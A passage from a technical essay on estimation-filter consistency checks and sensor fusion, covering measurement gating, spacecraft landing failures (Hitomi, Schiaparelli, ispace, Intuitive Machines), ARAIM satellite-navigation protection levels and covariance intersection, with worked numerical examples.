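The innovation tests do not detect the misplaced wall because its error ends up in both the prediction and the reading, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. A constant sensor bias also cancels if nothing else measures the distance.

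A slow drift in a sensor's error shifts the innovations only slightly, so it takes many readings to detect. Suppose the filter from the previous section has a gain of 0.1 and a range finder with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the sensor's error grows by 1 cm per second, the estimate follows it, and the innovations average 1 cm with a standard deviation of 21 cm. It takes nearly 1,800 readings, or three minutes, before that 1 cm is twice the standard deviation of the average, and by then the estimate is about 1.8 m wrong. An attacker who can alter the readings can exploit this, as a later section describes.

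Some errors have no effect on the readings. A robot that builds a map while locating itself measures only where things are relative to itself, so turning the robot and the whole map together by 10° would change none of its readings. According to *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015), a NEES above 1 typically appears when a filter treats its readings as information about something they cannot determine, such as this shared rotation.

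### Rejecting surprising readings

Many filters check each reading as it arrives and discard it if its NIS exceeds a threshold, which is called gating. For a reading that is a single number, a threshold of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations. In the wall example, the gate would discard the 4.0 m reading, and the estimate would stay at the predicted 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m.

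A large innovation can come from a bad reading or a bad prediction, and gating does not distinguish between them. Suppose a lidar with a standard deviation of 5 cm returns a random distance up to 30 m once in 1,000 readings, and the filter's estimate is badly wrong once in 10,000. After one large innovation, the odds are 10 to 1 that a bad reading caused it.

A second reading then arrives within 20 cm of the first. If the sensor's faults are independent, the chance of a second fault landing that close is about 1 in 75,000, whereas the readings would almost certainly agree if the estimate were wrong. The odds that the estimate is wrong become about 7,500 to 1. But if one sensor fault in ten freezes the output at a wrong value, the odds after the second reading are roughly even, and further readings from the same sensor don't help much. Telling a wrong estimate from a frozen sensor then requires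 other evidence, such as another sensor or a physical limit.

A gate that tests each reading separately doesn't do this calculation, and it can also make the filter reject correct readings. For example, if someone pushes the robot 3 m, the filter with the gain of 0.1 rejects every reading because its gate is at 63 cm. The filter's predicted variance grows a little at each step, which widens the gate, but the gate takes about three and a half minutes to reach 3 m. A gate set at a fixed distance or angle never widens.

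Gating also distorts the test statistics. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual reading of the NIS applies to the full set of innovations, not to the subset that passes the gate. For two-dimensional readings and a gate that should pass 95% of them, the accepted NIS values average 1.69 instead of 2, so a correct filter looks slightly pessimistic.

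Gating can make a faulty filter look correct. If the real noise is 50% larger than modelled, the accepted NIS values average 2.35, and a sample of 50 passes the NIS test about 85% of the time. Without the gate, the average is 4.5 and the test almost always detects the error. With the gate, the error shows up in the rejection rate, which is 26% instead of the expected 5%.

### Hitomi: the star tracker and the gyroscope

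Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched on 17 February 2016 and lost on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to a disagreement between two sensors. A gyroscope measured the satellite's rotation 32 times a second, and a star tracker reported the satellite's orientation four times a second, using camera images of the stars. A Kalman filter combined their measurements and estimated the gyroscope's bias.

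After each turn to a new target, the software reset the filter with a high gain so that observations could resume quickly. The bias estimate then jumped to a large value until the star tracker's readings brought it down. This had happened before without harm. On 26 March the star tracker started tracking at about 04:10 Japanese time, lost its lock shortly afterwards, and was tracking again by 04:14. The bias estimate had meanwhile stuck at 21.7° an hour, although the real bias was a fraction of a degree an hour.

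The software therefore calculated that the stationary satellite was turning, and it turned the satellite to compensate. The estimated orientation drifted from the real one by 1° every 2.8 minutes, and the gap was already more than 1° when the star tracker's readings returned. The designers had programmed the software to ignore star tracker readings that differed from the estimate by more than 1°, so it rejected every correct reading from then on.

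JAXA justifies the rule on the grounds that the star tracker had sporadic noise, that the gyroscope was accurate enough to manage without it for some time, and that operators on the ground could deal with anything unusual. But 1° is about 400 times the star tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds, and sporadic noise would not have produced thousands of readings an hour that agreed with one another.

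A separate check on the satellite's angle to the Sun could have caught the error, but the designers computed that angle from the filter's own estimate. They had considered using the Sun sensor instead, but its accurate field of view was 20°, narrower than the 30° range of normal pointing, and they wanted to avoid needless interruptions to observing. The satellite turned away from the Sun for nearly six hours while its software calculated that it was pointing correctly.

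The rejection rule alone would have left Hitomi turning once every 16 hours, but the satellite's response to the turning destroyed it. The reaction wheels, which control orientation by spinning, approached their limit, and the software switched to thrusters. A month earlier, staff at a support company had entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had checked them in the simulator. The thrusters spun the satellite faster until its solar panels broke off.

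JAXA describes two designs that would have avoided this. In the first, the software would have given priority to the star tracker, so the bias estimate would have corrected itself and the rotation would have stopped. With two trackers running, the software would also have needed a way to tell which one was working. In the second, a Sun sensor with a wide field of view and a 30° limit would have triggered a safe mode that reset the bias. At 22° an hour, the satellite would have reached that limit within three hours, well before the thrusters fired.

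### Schiaparelli: the radar and the orientation

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry as ESA's inspector general, reports in *EXOMARS 2016* that a check worked but the response to it did not use its result.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope set a flag when it reached its limit, and while the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum rate, although it was actually swinging back and forth. The project team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it, and it lasted much longer. At an illustrative rate of 150° per second, 15 milliseconds would add about 2° of error. The actual error was about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly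 upside down.

The radar altimeter then switched on and returned correct distances along its beam. To get an altitude, the software multiplied each distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km gave an altitude of 3.9 km below the ground.

The software compared the changes in velocity and altitude from the radar with those from the inertial sensors, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would mean a radar fault. They had also reasoned that the lander couldn't land without the radar, so they made the software use it anyway after five seconds. The software combined the radar's correct distance with the wrong tilt and calculated a negative altitude.

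The estimated altitude was below zero, which met the conditions for releasing the parachute and shutting down the engines. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the intended 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

Hitomi's rule would not have saved Schiaparelli, because rejecting the radar would have left the lander with no measurement of its height. The error was in the estimated tilt, which neither branch of the software's logic checked. Simple physical limits would have exposed it. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that the altitude is never negative and that it does not fall from 3.7 km to a negative value in a second. The radar echoes were also direct evidence that the estimated tilt was wrong, since an upside-down lander could not have received them from the ground. The inquiry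 board thought the lander might have been able to use the radar to recalculate its orientation and land safely.

The lander's simulations had not revealed the problem. Their parachute model left out pulsations in the canopy's area, and the board's analysis found that these pulsations alone could explain the fast swinging. Some simulated descents had still reached rates above 150° per second, but nobody followed them up with a worst-case analysis.

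### HAKUTO-R: the cliff that looked like a fault

On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Tokyo company ispace tried to land inside the Moon's Atlas crater. Its software compared each sensor measurement of its height above the ground with an estimated altitude (ispace, 2023). SpaceNews reports that the estimate came from inertial sensors and had matched the laser rangefinder until then.

When the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. To handle a rangefinder failure, the software was designed to reject measurements far from its estimate, so it treated the jump as a failure and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The cliff accounts for about 3 km of that gap. ispace didn't explain the rest in its announcement, but an altitude calculated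 from inertial sensors alone drifts.

The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s until it ran out of fuel, then fell. SpaceNews reports an impact speed of more than 100 m/s.

The sensor model was right here, but the world model was wrong because it left out the cliff. ispace had moved the landing site from a plain to a crater after the main design review in February 2021. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* reports that the company settled on the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace acknowledged that its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

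A terrain map in the filter would have predicted the jump, so the innovation would have been small. A rule that tested several readings together would also have helped, because after the rim the rangefinder's values should have kept falling in step with the lander's measured descent, unlike those of a frozen or random sensor. The software could then have reset its altitude to the rangefinder's value. It could also have checked its estimate without an altimeter, because an estimated altitude that stays at zero for minutes must be wrong if the lander detects no contact with the ground.

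We can't tell from these accidents how often gates do harm, because investigators report on flights that fail and not on flights where a gate correctly discarded a bad reading. ispace's next mission showed that its worry about its rangefinder was reasonable.

### Lunar altimeters since 2024

The US company Intuitive Machines landed its first spacecraft on the Moon in 2024 without using its laser rangefinder. Aerospace America reports that someone had left the device switched off before launch and that controllers could not switch it on remotely. For the second mission, the company added checks against this mistake and planned three passes over the landing site to calibrate the lasers, up from one on the first mission.

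The second lander also tipped over. This time the rangefinder worked, but badly. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) quotes Steve Altemus, the chief executive of Intuitive Machines, on "signal noise and distortion that did not allow for accurate altitude readings". He also blamed long shadows near the south pole and the software that recognised craters.

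ispace lost a second lander in June 2025. It carried a different rangefinder from the first mission's because, according to jatan.space, the vendor had discontinued the earlier model. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that the new rangefinder gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 m) above the ground, which was too late to slow down. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder hardware had performed worse than expected and ruled out the guidance software as the cause.

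After the first crash, the company promised to change its software and widen its simulations. Nothing in the second analysis suggests that the software rejected good readings again, but the second flight hardly tested the change. The target was Mare Frigoris, a lava plain, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The software also had no early altitude readings to accept or reject, so a gate that trusted the sensor more would have made no difference.

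The planned fixes mostly concern hardware. ispace expects new rangefinders and more testing to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions. Intuitive Machines plans to fit its third lander with redundant and dissimilar altimeters, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025). Two altimeters that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, so if they agree with each other but not with the filter's prediction, the error is more likely to be in the filter's estimate. If they disagree, the software still needs some reason to prefer one.

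No one has tried this in flight yet. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that none of the four robotic landers NASA had expected to launch that year had done so, and that Intuitive Machines' third mission had slipped into 2027.

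## Certified error bounds in satellite navigation

The tests in the previous section can reveal that a filter's model is wrong, but not how large the error in its estimate might be. A pilot descending through cloud on satellite navigation needs that figure before relying on the position. Aviation engineers have spent decades working out how to compute it, and their method is the most developed example of basing a safety claim on an explicit model of sensor errors.

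### What the system promises

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites with known orbits and converts each time into a range. It must solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs four satellites. Any additional satellites let it check the others.

The strictest service considered here is LPV-200, which guides an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 m) above the runway. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's website, gives the requirements:

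- The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. It is 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally.
- The time to alert is how quickly the system must warn the pilot once the error exceeds that limit. It is 6 seconds.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. It may be at most 2 in 10 million per approach.

The receiver cannot measure its own error, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the true error may exceed with no more than the permitted probability. The pilot may continue if the vertical protection level is 28 m but not if it is 40 m, even though the actual error is probably a few metres. A separate requirement keeps the vertical error below 4 m 95% of the time, so the typical error is far smaller than the bound.

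The receiver can therefore always declare its position unusable. The aircraft then has to divert or use a different landing aid, which is safe as long as it doesn't happen too often in the middle of an approach. International standards allow an interruption from any cause in 8 of every million 15-second intervals, and designers typically assign half of that allowance to false alerts from the receiver's own checks.

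### Range errors and their overbounds

Satellites broadcast their orbits and clock settings with small errors. The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, and the lower atmosphere both delay the signal. Reflections near the aircraft and receiver noise add more error. The ionospheric delay depends on frequency in a known way, so a receiver that uses two frequencies can remove nearly all of it, but combining the two measurements multiplies the receiver noise by about 2.6.

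The table shows standard deviations computed from the error models published by the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American body. The calculation uses the 0.75 m that the subgroup assumes for the satellite in its worked example.

| Source | Satellite overhead | Satellite 5° above the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite orbit and clock | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.12 m | 1.23 m |
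| Reflections and receiver noise | 0.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Combined | 0.88 m | 1.91 m |

These figures are deliberately larger than the standard deviations of the real errors, because each one describes an overbound. An overbound is a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, that gives large errors at least as much probability as they really have. To build one, engineers collect a few years of errors for a satellite, plot how often the error exceeds each size, and choose the narrowest Gaussian that gives at least as high a frequency at every size.

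Suppose 99% of a satellite's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 3 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.04 m. A Gaussian that covers the tails down to a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs a standard deviation of 2.2 m, and one that covers them at every probability needs 3 m. So a small share of less accurate readings can double or triple the standard deviation that the receiver has to use.

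Engineers can only measure range errors one satellite at a time, but the pilot cares about the position error, which is a weighted sum of the range errors. The bound on each range is useful only if it carries over to the sum. The usual argument starts with a Gaussian shifted upwards by a small amount and wide enough that the real error is no more likely than the Gaussian to exceed any threshold. The two can be drawn together at matching percentiles, so that whenever the real error takes its 70th-percentile value, the Gaussian takes its own 70th-percentile value. The Gaussian value is then at least as large in every draw. If the same holds for each satellite, the sum of the Gaussian values is always at least as large as the sum of the real errors. The sum of Gaussians is also a Gaussian, so it overbounds the position error on the upper side, and a mirror-image Gaussian shifted downwards covers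 the lower side.

The shift b is called the nominal bias. A satellite with a negative weight in the position swaps the upper and lower bounds, so the biases add up without regard to sign:

position bias = |s₁|·b₁ + |s₂|·b₂ + …

where s is each satellite's weight. A single Gaussian centred on zero, with no shift, also survives addition, but only if the real errors are symmetric and have a single peak.

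The argument holds only if errors are independent from one satellite to the next. If they share a cause, as the beam errors did when a misplaced wall affected the robot with 100 beams, their sum can exceed its bound even if engineers chose each part of that bound carefully.

### Checking the satellites against one another

An overbound covers the range errors of a satellite that is working normally. If a satellite's clock starts to drift rapidly, its range error can reach kilometres, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover that error would make every protection level too large to be useful. Engineers instead treat such an event as a fault, assigning it a probability but assuming nothing about its size, and rely on the receiver to detect it.

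Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) detects faults by comparing redundant measurements. *Advanced RAIM* illustrates this with two measurements of one quantity, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they read 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5. Their difference should have a standard deviation of √2, so a difference of 10 is about 7 standard deviations, which working sensors would produce about once in 700 billion tries. At least one measurement is faulty, but two measurements can't show which. If both had the same error of 10, they would agree and the test would not detect the fault.

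Airliners have used RAIM since the 1990s. In *Advanced RAIM*, a presentation to an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) workshop, Berz (2026) calls RAIM an essential part of most air transport operations today. RAIM uses only GPS, protects only the horizontal position, and assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time.

Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) removes those limits by using two frequencies and several constellations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. The receiver gets a fault probability from the ground for each satellite and for each constellation as a whole. With ten satellites in two constellations, there are 12 basic faults and 4,096 combinations of them. The receiver works through the combinations, starting with the simplest, until the rest are together so improbable that it can count their total probability directly against the risk budget.

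For each fault on its list, the receiver compares the position computed from all satellites with the position computed without the satellites that the fault would affect. If the two differ by more than a threshold T, the receiver raises an alert or looks for a consistent set of satellites. Otherwise, the error of the first position is at most T plus the error of the second. The second position doesn't use the affected satellites, so its error has a known distribution whatever the fault did.

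Because of this step, ARAIM needs no likelihood for faulty measurements. The bound holds whether a fault adds 5 m or 5,000 km to the range, whereas the beam model in the second section had to assign a density to every possible wrong reading.

### A vertical protection level, worked through

With Q(u) as the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u, the vertical protection level (VPL) is the value that solves

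2·Q((VPL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₖ·Q((VPL − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk

The first term covers the case with no fault, and the sum covers the listed faults. For fault k, pₖ is the probability, Tₖ is the threshold, σₖ is the standard deviation of the solution computed without the suspected satellites, and bₖ is the bias of that solution.

Take a single suspected satellite, no biases, and a permitted risk of 2 in 10 million, split equally between the two terms.

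- With all the satellites, the height has a standard deviation of 3 m. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, once in 10 million times. The fault-free bound is 5.33 × 3 = 16 m.
- Without the suspected satellite, the standard deviation is 5 m. When nothing is wrong, the gap between the two solutions has a standard deviation of √(5² − 3²) = 4 m.
- The designers allow 4 false alerts in a million, which corresponds to 4.6 standard deviations of the gap. The threshold is 4.6 × 4 = 18.4 m.
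- The satellite is faulty with a probability of 1 in 100,000. To keep the joint risk at 1 in 10 million, the reduced solution may exceed its allowance 1% of the time, or 2.33 standard deviations. That adds 2.33 × 5 = 11.6 m.

The bound for the faulty case is 18.4 + 11.6 = 30 m. This is the larger of the two bounds, so the protection level is 30 m, which is under the limit of 35 m. More than half of the protection level comes from the threshold, which is high only to prevent false alerts.

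The equal split was a convenience. An error of 30 m is ten standard deviations, so the fault-free term is practically zero there. Solving the equation therefore leaves the whole budget for the faulty satellite and gives a protection level of 28.7 m. Covering only one satellite was a much bigger simplification. With ten such satellites, the allowance for false alerts would have to be divided among ten tests, which would raise each threshold to 20.3 m, and the protection level would be 34.7 m. The WG-C subgroup's algorithm uses a stricter total budget of 1 in 10 million and sets aside 2% of it for the horizontal error. Even without the set-aside, the stricter total gives 35.7 m, and the receiver would refuse the approach.

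A bias of up to 0.5 m per satellite also adds 2.9 m to one of the reduced solutions in the subgroup's example. The same amount would raise the single-satellite bound from 30 m to 32.9 m.

The subgroup notes that keeping errors below 35 m is not enough, since an undetected error of 30 m would be dangerous if it were common. Its algorithm therefore also limits the standard deviation of the height to 1.87 m, using a less cautious error model than the one for the protection level. The round numbers would exceed this limit too, because with the settings from the subgroup's simulations, a geometry that gives a standard deviation of 3 m under the cautious model can't meet it.

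Its example has better geometry and ten satellites, five in each of two constellations. The protection level is 18.3 m. The fault that matters most is the failure of a whole constellation, with an assumed probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times that of a single-satellite failure. After such a failure, the receiver has to rely on the five satellites in the other constellation.

The equation describes one instant, but an approach lasts a few minutes, and a fault can begin at any point during it. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, by Blanch, Walter and colleagues, proposes updates that account for this exposure over time and for the added risk when a receiver excludes a satellite and continues without it.

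### Monitoring from the ground

Satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS), such as WAAS in the United States and EGNOS in Europe, do the checking on the ground instead. Their reference stations are at surveyed positions, so the system can calculate what each range should be and compute the error directly. Central computers turn the errors into corrections, estimate how much error remains after correction, and send both to aircraft through geostationary satellites. The computers also widen the stated uncertainty to cover faults that the stations might not have detected yet. The aircraft then multiplies the standard deviation by 5.33, as in the fault-free line of the example above.

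When the WG-C subgroup wrote its 2019 document, SBAS was the only source of LPV-200 guidance. SBAS has to detect a fault and broadcast a warning within six seconds, which takes a dense network of stations and a permanent satellite link. The link does not reach the Arctic, where geostationary satellites are below the horizon or barely above it. With ARAIM, the aircraft meets the six-second deadline itself, so the ground network can update its data monthly.

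### Where the fault probabilities come from

The protection level is only as reliable as the fault probability of 1 in 100,000, and estimating that probability requires first deciding what counts as a fault. In *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) insist on a precise definition so that all observers can agree on whether a fault has occurred. In the 2016 conference version, they classify faults by root cause. A fault is a satellite fault if its cause could affect only one satellite, and a constellation fault if its cause could affect several at once.

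Milner's *Bayesian Inference of GNSS Failures* reports that the GPS performance standard defines a major failure as a range error greater than 4.42 times the accuracy that the satellite broadcasts. A Gaussian error would exceed this threshold about once in 100,000 times. For a broadcast accuracy of 2.4 m, the threshold is 10.6 m. Galileo's commitments use a fixed limit, and Alonso Alonso's *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM* counted faults over a five-year window with a limit of 39.78 m. With this limit, a Galileo error of 30 m is not a fault, so the overbound has to cover it. A higher limit therefore lowers the fault count but widens the overbound.

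Once a fault is defined, a satellite's fault rate can be measured. Thirty satellites accumulate about 263,000 satellite-hours a year, so a rate of one fault per 100,000 satellite-hours means two or three faults a year, which monitoring stations would notice. The probability of finding a satellite in a faulty state is the fault rate multiplied by how long a fault lasts. The EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) stresses that someone outside the aircraft must therefore flag faults within a known time, because unflagged faults would accumulate.

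Checking the claimed probability of 1 in 10 million doesn't require observing such a rare event, because the claim multiplies a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 by a 1% tail of the reduced solution. A few hundred independent errors are enough to check a 1% tail, which largely avoids the limit on testing for rare errors described earlier. The fault-free case uses 5.33 standard deviations, which is beyond the range of the data, but at 30 m the example leaves room for ten standard deviations.

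Estimates of the constellation fault rate have no such support. Thirty fault-free years of one constellation would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 90,000 per hour, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 million would take about 34,000 years. The same subgroup's *Milestone 3 Report* (2016) says that today's RAIM treats the probability of a constellation failure as negligible, and that aviation accepted this without historical evidence. In ARAIM, the probability comes mainly from the published commitments of the governments that run the constellations. *Advanced RAIM* says that service history alone can't guarantee probabilities this low, and that the operators are unlikely to accept liability if they break their commitments.

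Other conditions helped engineers make a case that regulators could accept. Observers can afterwards reconstruct a satellite's true orbit and clock from a global network of receivers, so the error data don't depend on the aircraft's equipment. The list of threats is short. The table in Berz's presentation has eight categories, including clock and orbit errors, distorted signals, the ionosphere, and reflections, and it separates normal behaviour from faults in one satellite and faults in several. The approval of LPV-200 on WAAS relied heavily on three years of service history.

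### When the tails are heavy

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Jackknife ARAIM*, compared broadcast orbits and clocks with precise ones for 2020 through 2022. Galileo's errors had a smaller standard deviation than those of GPS but much heavier tails, as in the 1 m and 3 m example above, so a Gaussian overbound has to be several times wider than the ordinary errors.

Yan and colleagues simulated a day of service at 288 places around the world. With GPS alone and Gaussian overbounds, the 99.5th percentile of the protection level exceeded 50 m at most places. Adding Galileo raised it above 60 m. They attribute the increase to the tails of Galileo's error distribution, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. A receiver can't detect the failure of its only constellation, so the GPS-only runs must have left out that fault, while the two-constellation runs had to allow for it.

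Their remedy is an overbound with two parts, a narrow Gaussian for the core of the errors and a wider one for the tails. The bound stays valid when errors are added, but the sum is no longer Gaussian, so the software has to compute its distribution numerically. They also test each suspected range instead of comparing positions, which is equivalent but faster for single faults. With both constellations, the 99.5% protection level fell below 40 m at most places, and an aircraft could fly the approach more than 92% of the time.

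| Share of the time that LPV-200 must be available | Coverage of the Earth, Gaussian overbounds | Coverage of the Earth, two-part overbounds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 54% | 99% |
| 95% | 0% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 4% |

The *Milestone 2 Report* counts a service level as achieved if it is available 99.5% of the time in 90% of the area considered. The new method is still far from that target. It is also slow, taking a median of 60 seconds on a laptop to compute one position with two constellations, ten times the time to alert. No error exceeded its protection level with either method, but about 41,000 simulated cases are too few to confirm a risk as low as 1 in 10 million.

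Earlier studies, using much the same protection-level equation, had found that GPS and Galileo together could provide LPV-200 almost everywhere. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Galileo error bounds, which the earlier studies assumed to be much tighter than the ones Yan and colleagues derived from the data.

### The standards in 2026

ARAIM doesn't yet guide aircraft down to runways. The horizontal service is planned for about 2026 and the vertical one for about 2030, according to the schedule presented in Lima in September 2026 by Berz, who leads ICAO's working group on the ARAIM standards. The horizontal service will begin with default fault probabilities and error bounds tied to the constellation operators' commitments in ICAO's standards. Later, one organisation per constellation will analyse monitoring data and issue updated values, which the navigation satellites will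 broadcast. The United States is developing this for GPS and the European Union for Galileo, while standards bodies and manufacturers work on the receivers.

The vertical service depends on the performance that operators are willing to certify, because a receiver can use only what is certified. The *Milestone 2 Report* found that GPS ranges were accurate to about 1 m or better, but that the smallest accuracy figure GPS could broadcast was 2.4 m. With a figure of 2 m, the simulations could not support LPV-200, although GPS was accurate enough for it in practice. The *Milestone 3 Report* predicted that SBAS would dominate vertical guidance for perhaps 20 years in the areas it covers.

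### Faults that were not on the list

In 1993 a GPS satellite began to transmit a distorted waveform. Receivers of different designs measured different ranges from the same signal, so corrections from a reference station left some users with errors of several metres. Engineers had not modelled this fault before, but it is now on the list of faults as signal deformation.

RAIM's assumption of one fault at a time has also failed. Yan and colleagues report that from 28 May to 2 June 2002, a wrong ionospheric correction caused range errors of up to 16 m on several GPS satellites at once for single-frequency users.

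The hardest fault to detect is one that leaves all the ranges consistent. To compute orbits in the coordinates that receivers use, operators need the direction of the Earth's axis and the angle of its rotation. If the angle is wrong, the whole constellation appears slightly rotated. The ranges still agree, but every receiver computes a position rotated by the same angle. An error of one millionth of a radian moves a point on the equator by about 6 m. Comparisons within one constellation cannot reveal this error, just as the mapping robot in the previous section could not detect that it had turned together with its whole map.

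The *Milestone 2 Report* says that an error of this kind affected one GPS satellite on 17 June 2012 and may explain the failure of 1 and 2 April 2014, when most satellites in Russia's GLONASS constellation were faulty. *Advanced RAIM* describes another GLONASS incident, in which some satellites switched to a new clock reference while others stayed on the old one. Today's RAIM does not account for any of these errors. ARAIM does, and detects them by comparing constellations.

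The WG-C subgroup also added a safeguard against unlisted faults. The receiver computes one overall measure of how much the ranges disagree. If that measure is too large but every test for a listed fault passes, the receiver must treat its protection level as invalid. The subgroup notes that this safeguard doesn't add protection against listed faults or reduce performance. The check can't detect an unlisted fault that keeps the ranges consistent.

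ARAIM's list still omits simultaneous faults in two constellations, which the designers consider unlikely enough to ignore, and deliberate false signals, which a later section covers.

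## Combining sensors whose errors may be related

The bounds in satellite navigation hold only if the range errors of different satellites are independent. The same condition applies whenever software combines two estimates of the same quantity, such as a car's position from its lidar and from its cameras. If the errors are related, the result is overconfident, as it was for the robot that aimed 100 beams at one misplaced wall. Several sensors can also fail together, which defeats the purpose of carrying more than one.

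### Two estimates of one distance

Suppose two estimates of a distance each have a variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average = (1 + 1 + 2ρ) / 4 = (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two sensor readings that each have an error variance of 1 gives an error variance of 0.5 if the errors are independent and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8. Software that assumes independence computes 0.5 in both cases. If the errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average exceeds the software's three-sigma bound 2.5% of the time instead of 0.27%.

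Adding a less accurate second estimate can make the result worse than using the first alone. If the second estimate's variance is 4 and the correlation is still 0.8, weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance gives a computed variance of 0.8. The real variance is 1.31, compared with 1 for the first estimate alone.

Bar-Shalom and Campo worked out the best weights when the correlation is known. In this example they are 1.33 for the first estimate and −0.33 for the second, giving a real variance of 0.8. The second weight is negative because the second estimate usually errs in the same direction as the first and by more, so the difference between them indicates the direction of both errors.

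Setting an unknown correlation to 1 as a worst case can make the combined estimate look more accurate than it is. For two sensors with error variances of 1 and 4, the best weights would be 2 and −1, with a computed variance of zero. If the errors were independent, the variance with those weights would be 8. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, warn that picking any single value for an unknown correlation leads to an underestimate of the error. A safe method therefore has to allow for every possible value.

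### Information counted twice

Correlations often arise because estimates share data. Suppose robots A and B each measure the position of a parked van, with independent errors of variance 1. A sends its estimate to B, which averages the two and correctly computes a variance of 0.5. B sends the average back. If A treats the average as new evidence, A computes a variance of 0.33, but the real variance is 0.56, because A's reading counts twice.

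The error grows with every message. If the robots keep exchanging estimates this way, the computed variance after ten messages is 1/144, while the real variance is still 0.53. The computed standard deviation is nearly nine times too small, although neither robot has taken another reading.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists two other common sources of unknown correlation: combining the outputs of separate filters that track the same object, and reusing a map. For example, two radar stations may track an aircraft with filters that both assume steady flight. When the aircraft turns, both estimates lag behind it in the same direction, even if the radars' own errors are unrelated.

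Sending all the raw readings to one computer avoids double counting. Cros and colleagues note that this usually gives better estimates but needs more communication and depends on a single computer. In a network without a central computer, the correlation between two estimates depends on every earlier exchange, and tracking them all takes too much time and communication.

### Covariance intersection

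Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a way of combining two estimates that stays valid whatever the correlation. It rests on an inequality that holds for any numbers p and q and any ω between 0 and 1:

(p + q)² ≤ p²/ω + q²/(1 − ω)

The right side minus the left side equals ((1 − ω)·p − ω·q)² / (ω·(1 − ω)), which is never negative. Now let p and q be the two weighted errors that add up to the error of the combined estimate. Averaging over many trials shows that the combined variance is never larger than it would be if the errors were independent with variances A/ω and B/(1 − ω), where A and B are the original variances. The correlation does not appear in this bound. The software can therefore enlarge the two variances in this way and combine the estimates as if they were independent:

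P⁻¹ = ω·A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·B⁻¹

x = P·(ω·A⁻¹·x_A + (1 − ω)·B⁻¹·x_B)

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates, x is the combined one and P is the bound on its variance. If the state has several quantities, A, B and P are covariance matrices, and the same argument applies to the error in every direction. The software usually chooses the ω that gives the smallest P, measured for example by the sum of its variances. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), the guarantee requires A and B to be at least as large as the real covariances.

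For the two estimates with a variance of 1, covariance intersection gives P⁻¹ = ω + (1 − ω) = 1, so the combined variance is 1 for any ω. The actual variance of their average is 0.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and it reaches 1 only if the errors are identical. When the estimates are of a single quantity, covariance intersection never gives a smaller variance than the better of the two.

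With two or more quantities, covariance intersection can give a better overall estimate than either sensor alone. Suppose two radars observe a car from perpendicular directions. Each measures the distance along its own line of sight with a standard deviation of 1 m and the position across that line with a standard deviation of 10 m. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.98 m² in both directions, or a standard deviation of 1.4 m. Assuming independence would give 1.0 m. The extra 0.4 m is needed because the errors in the two radars' accurate coordinates may be related. If those errors were identical, combining the two coordinates would give a variance of 2 m² along the diagonal.

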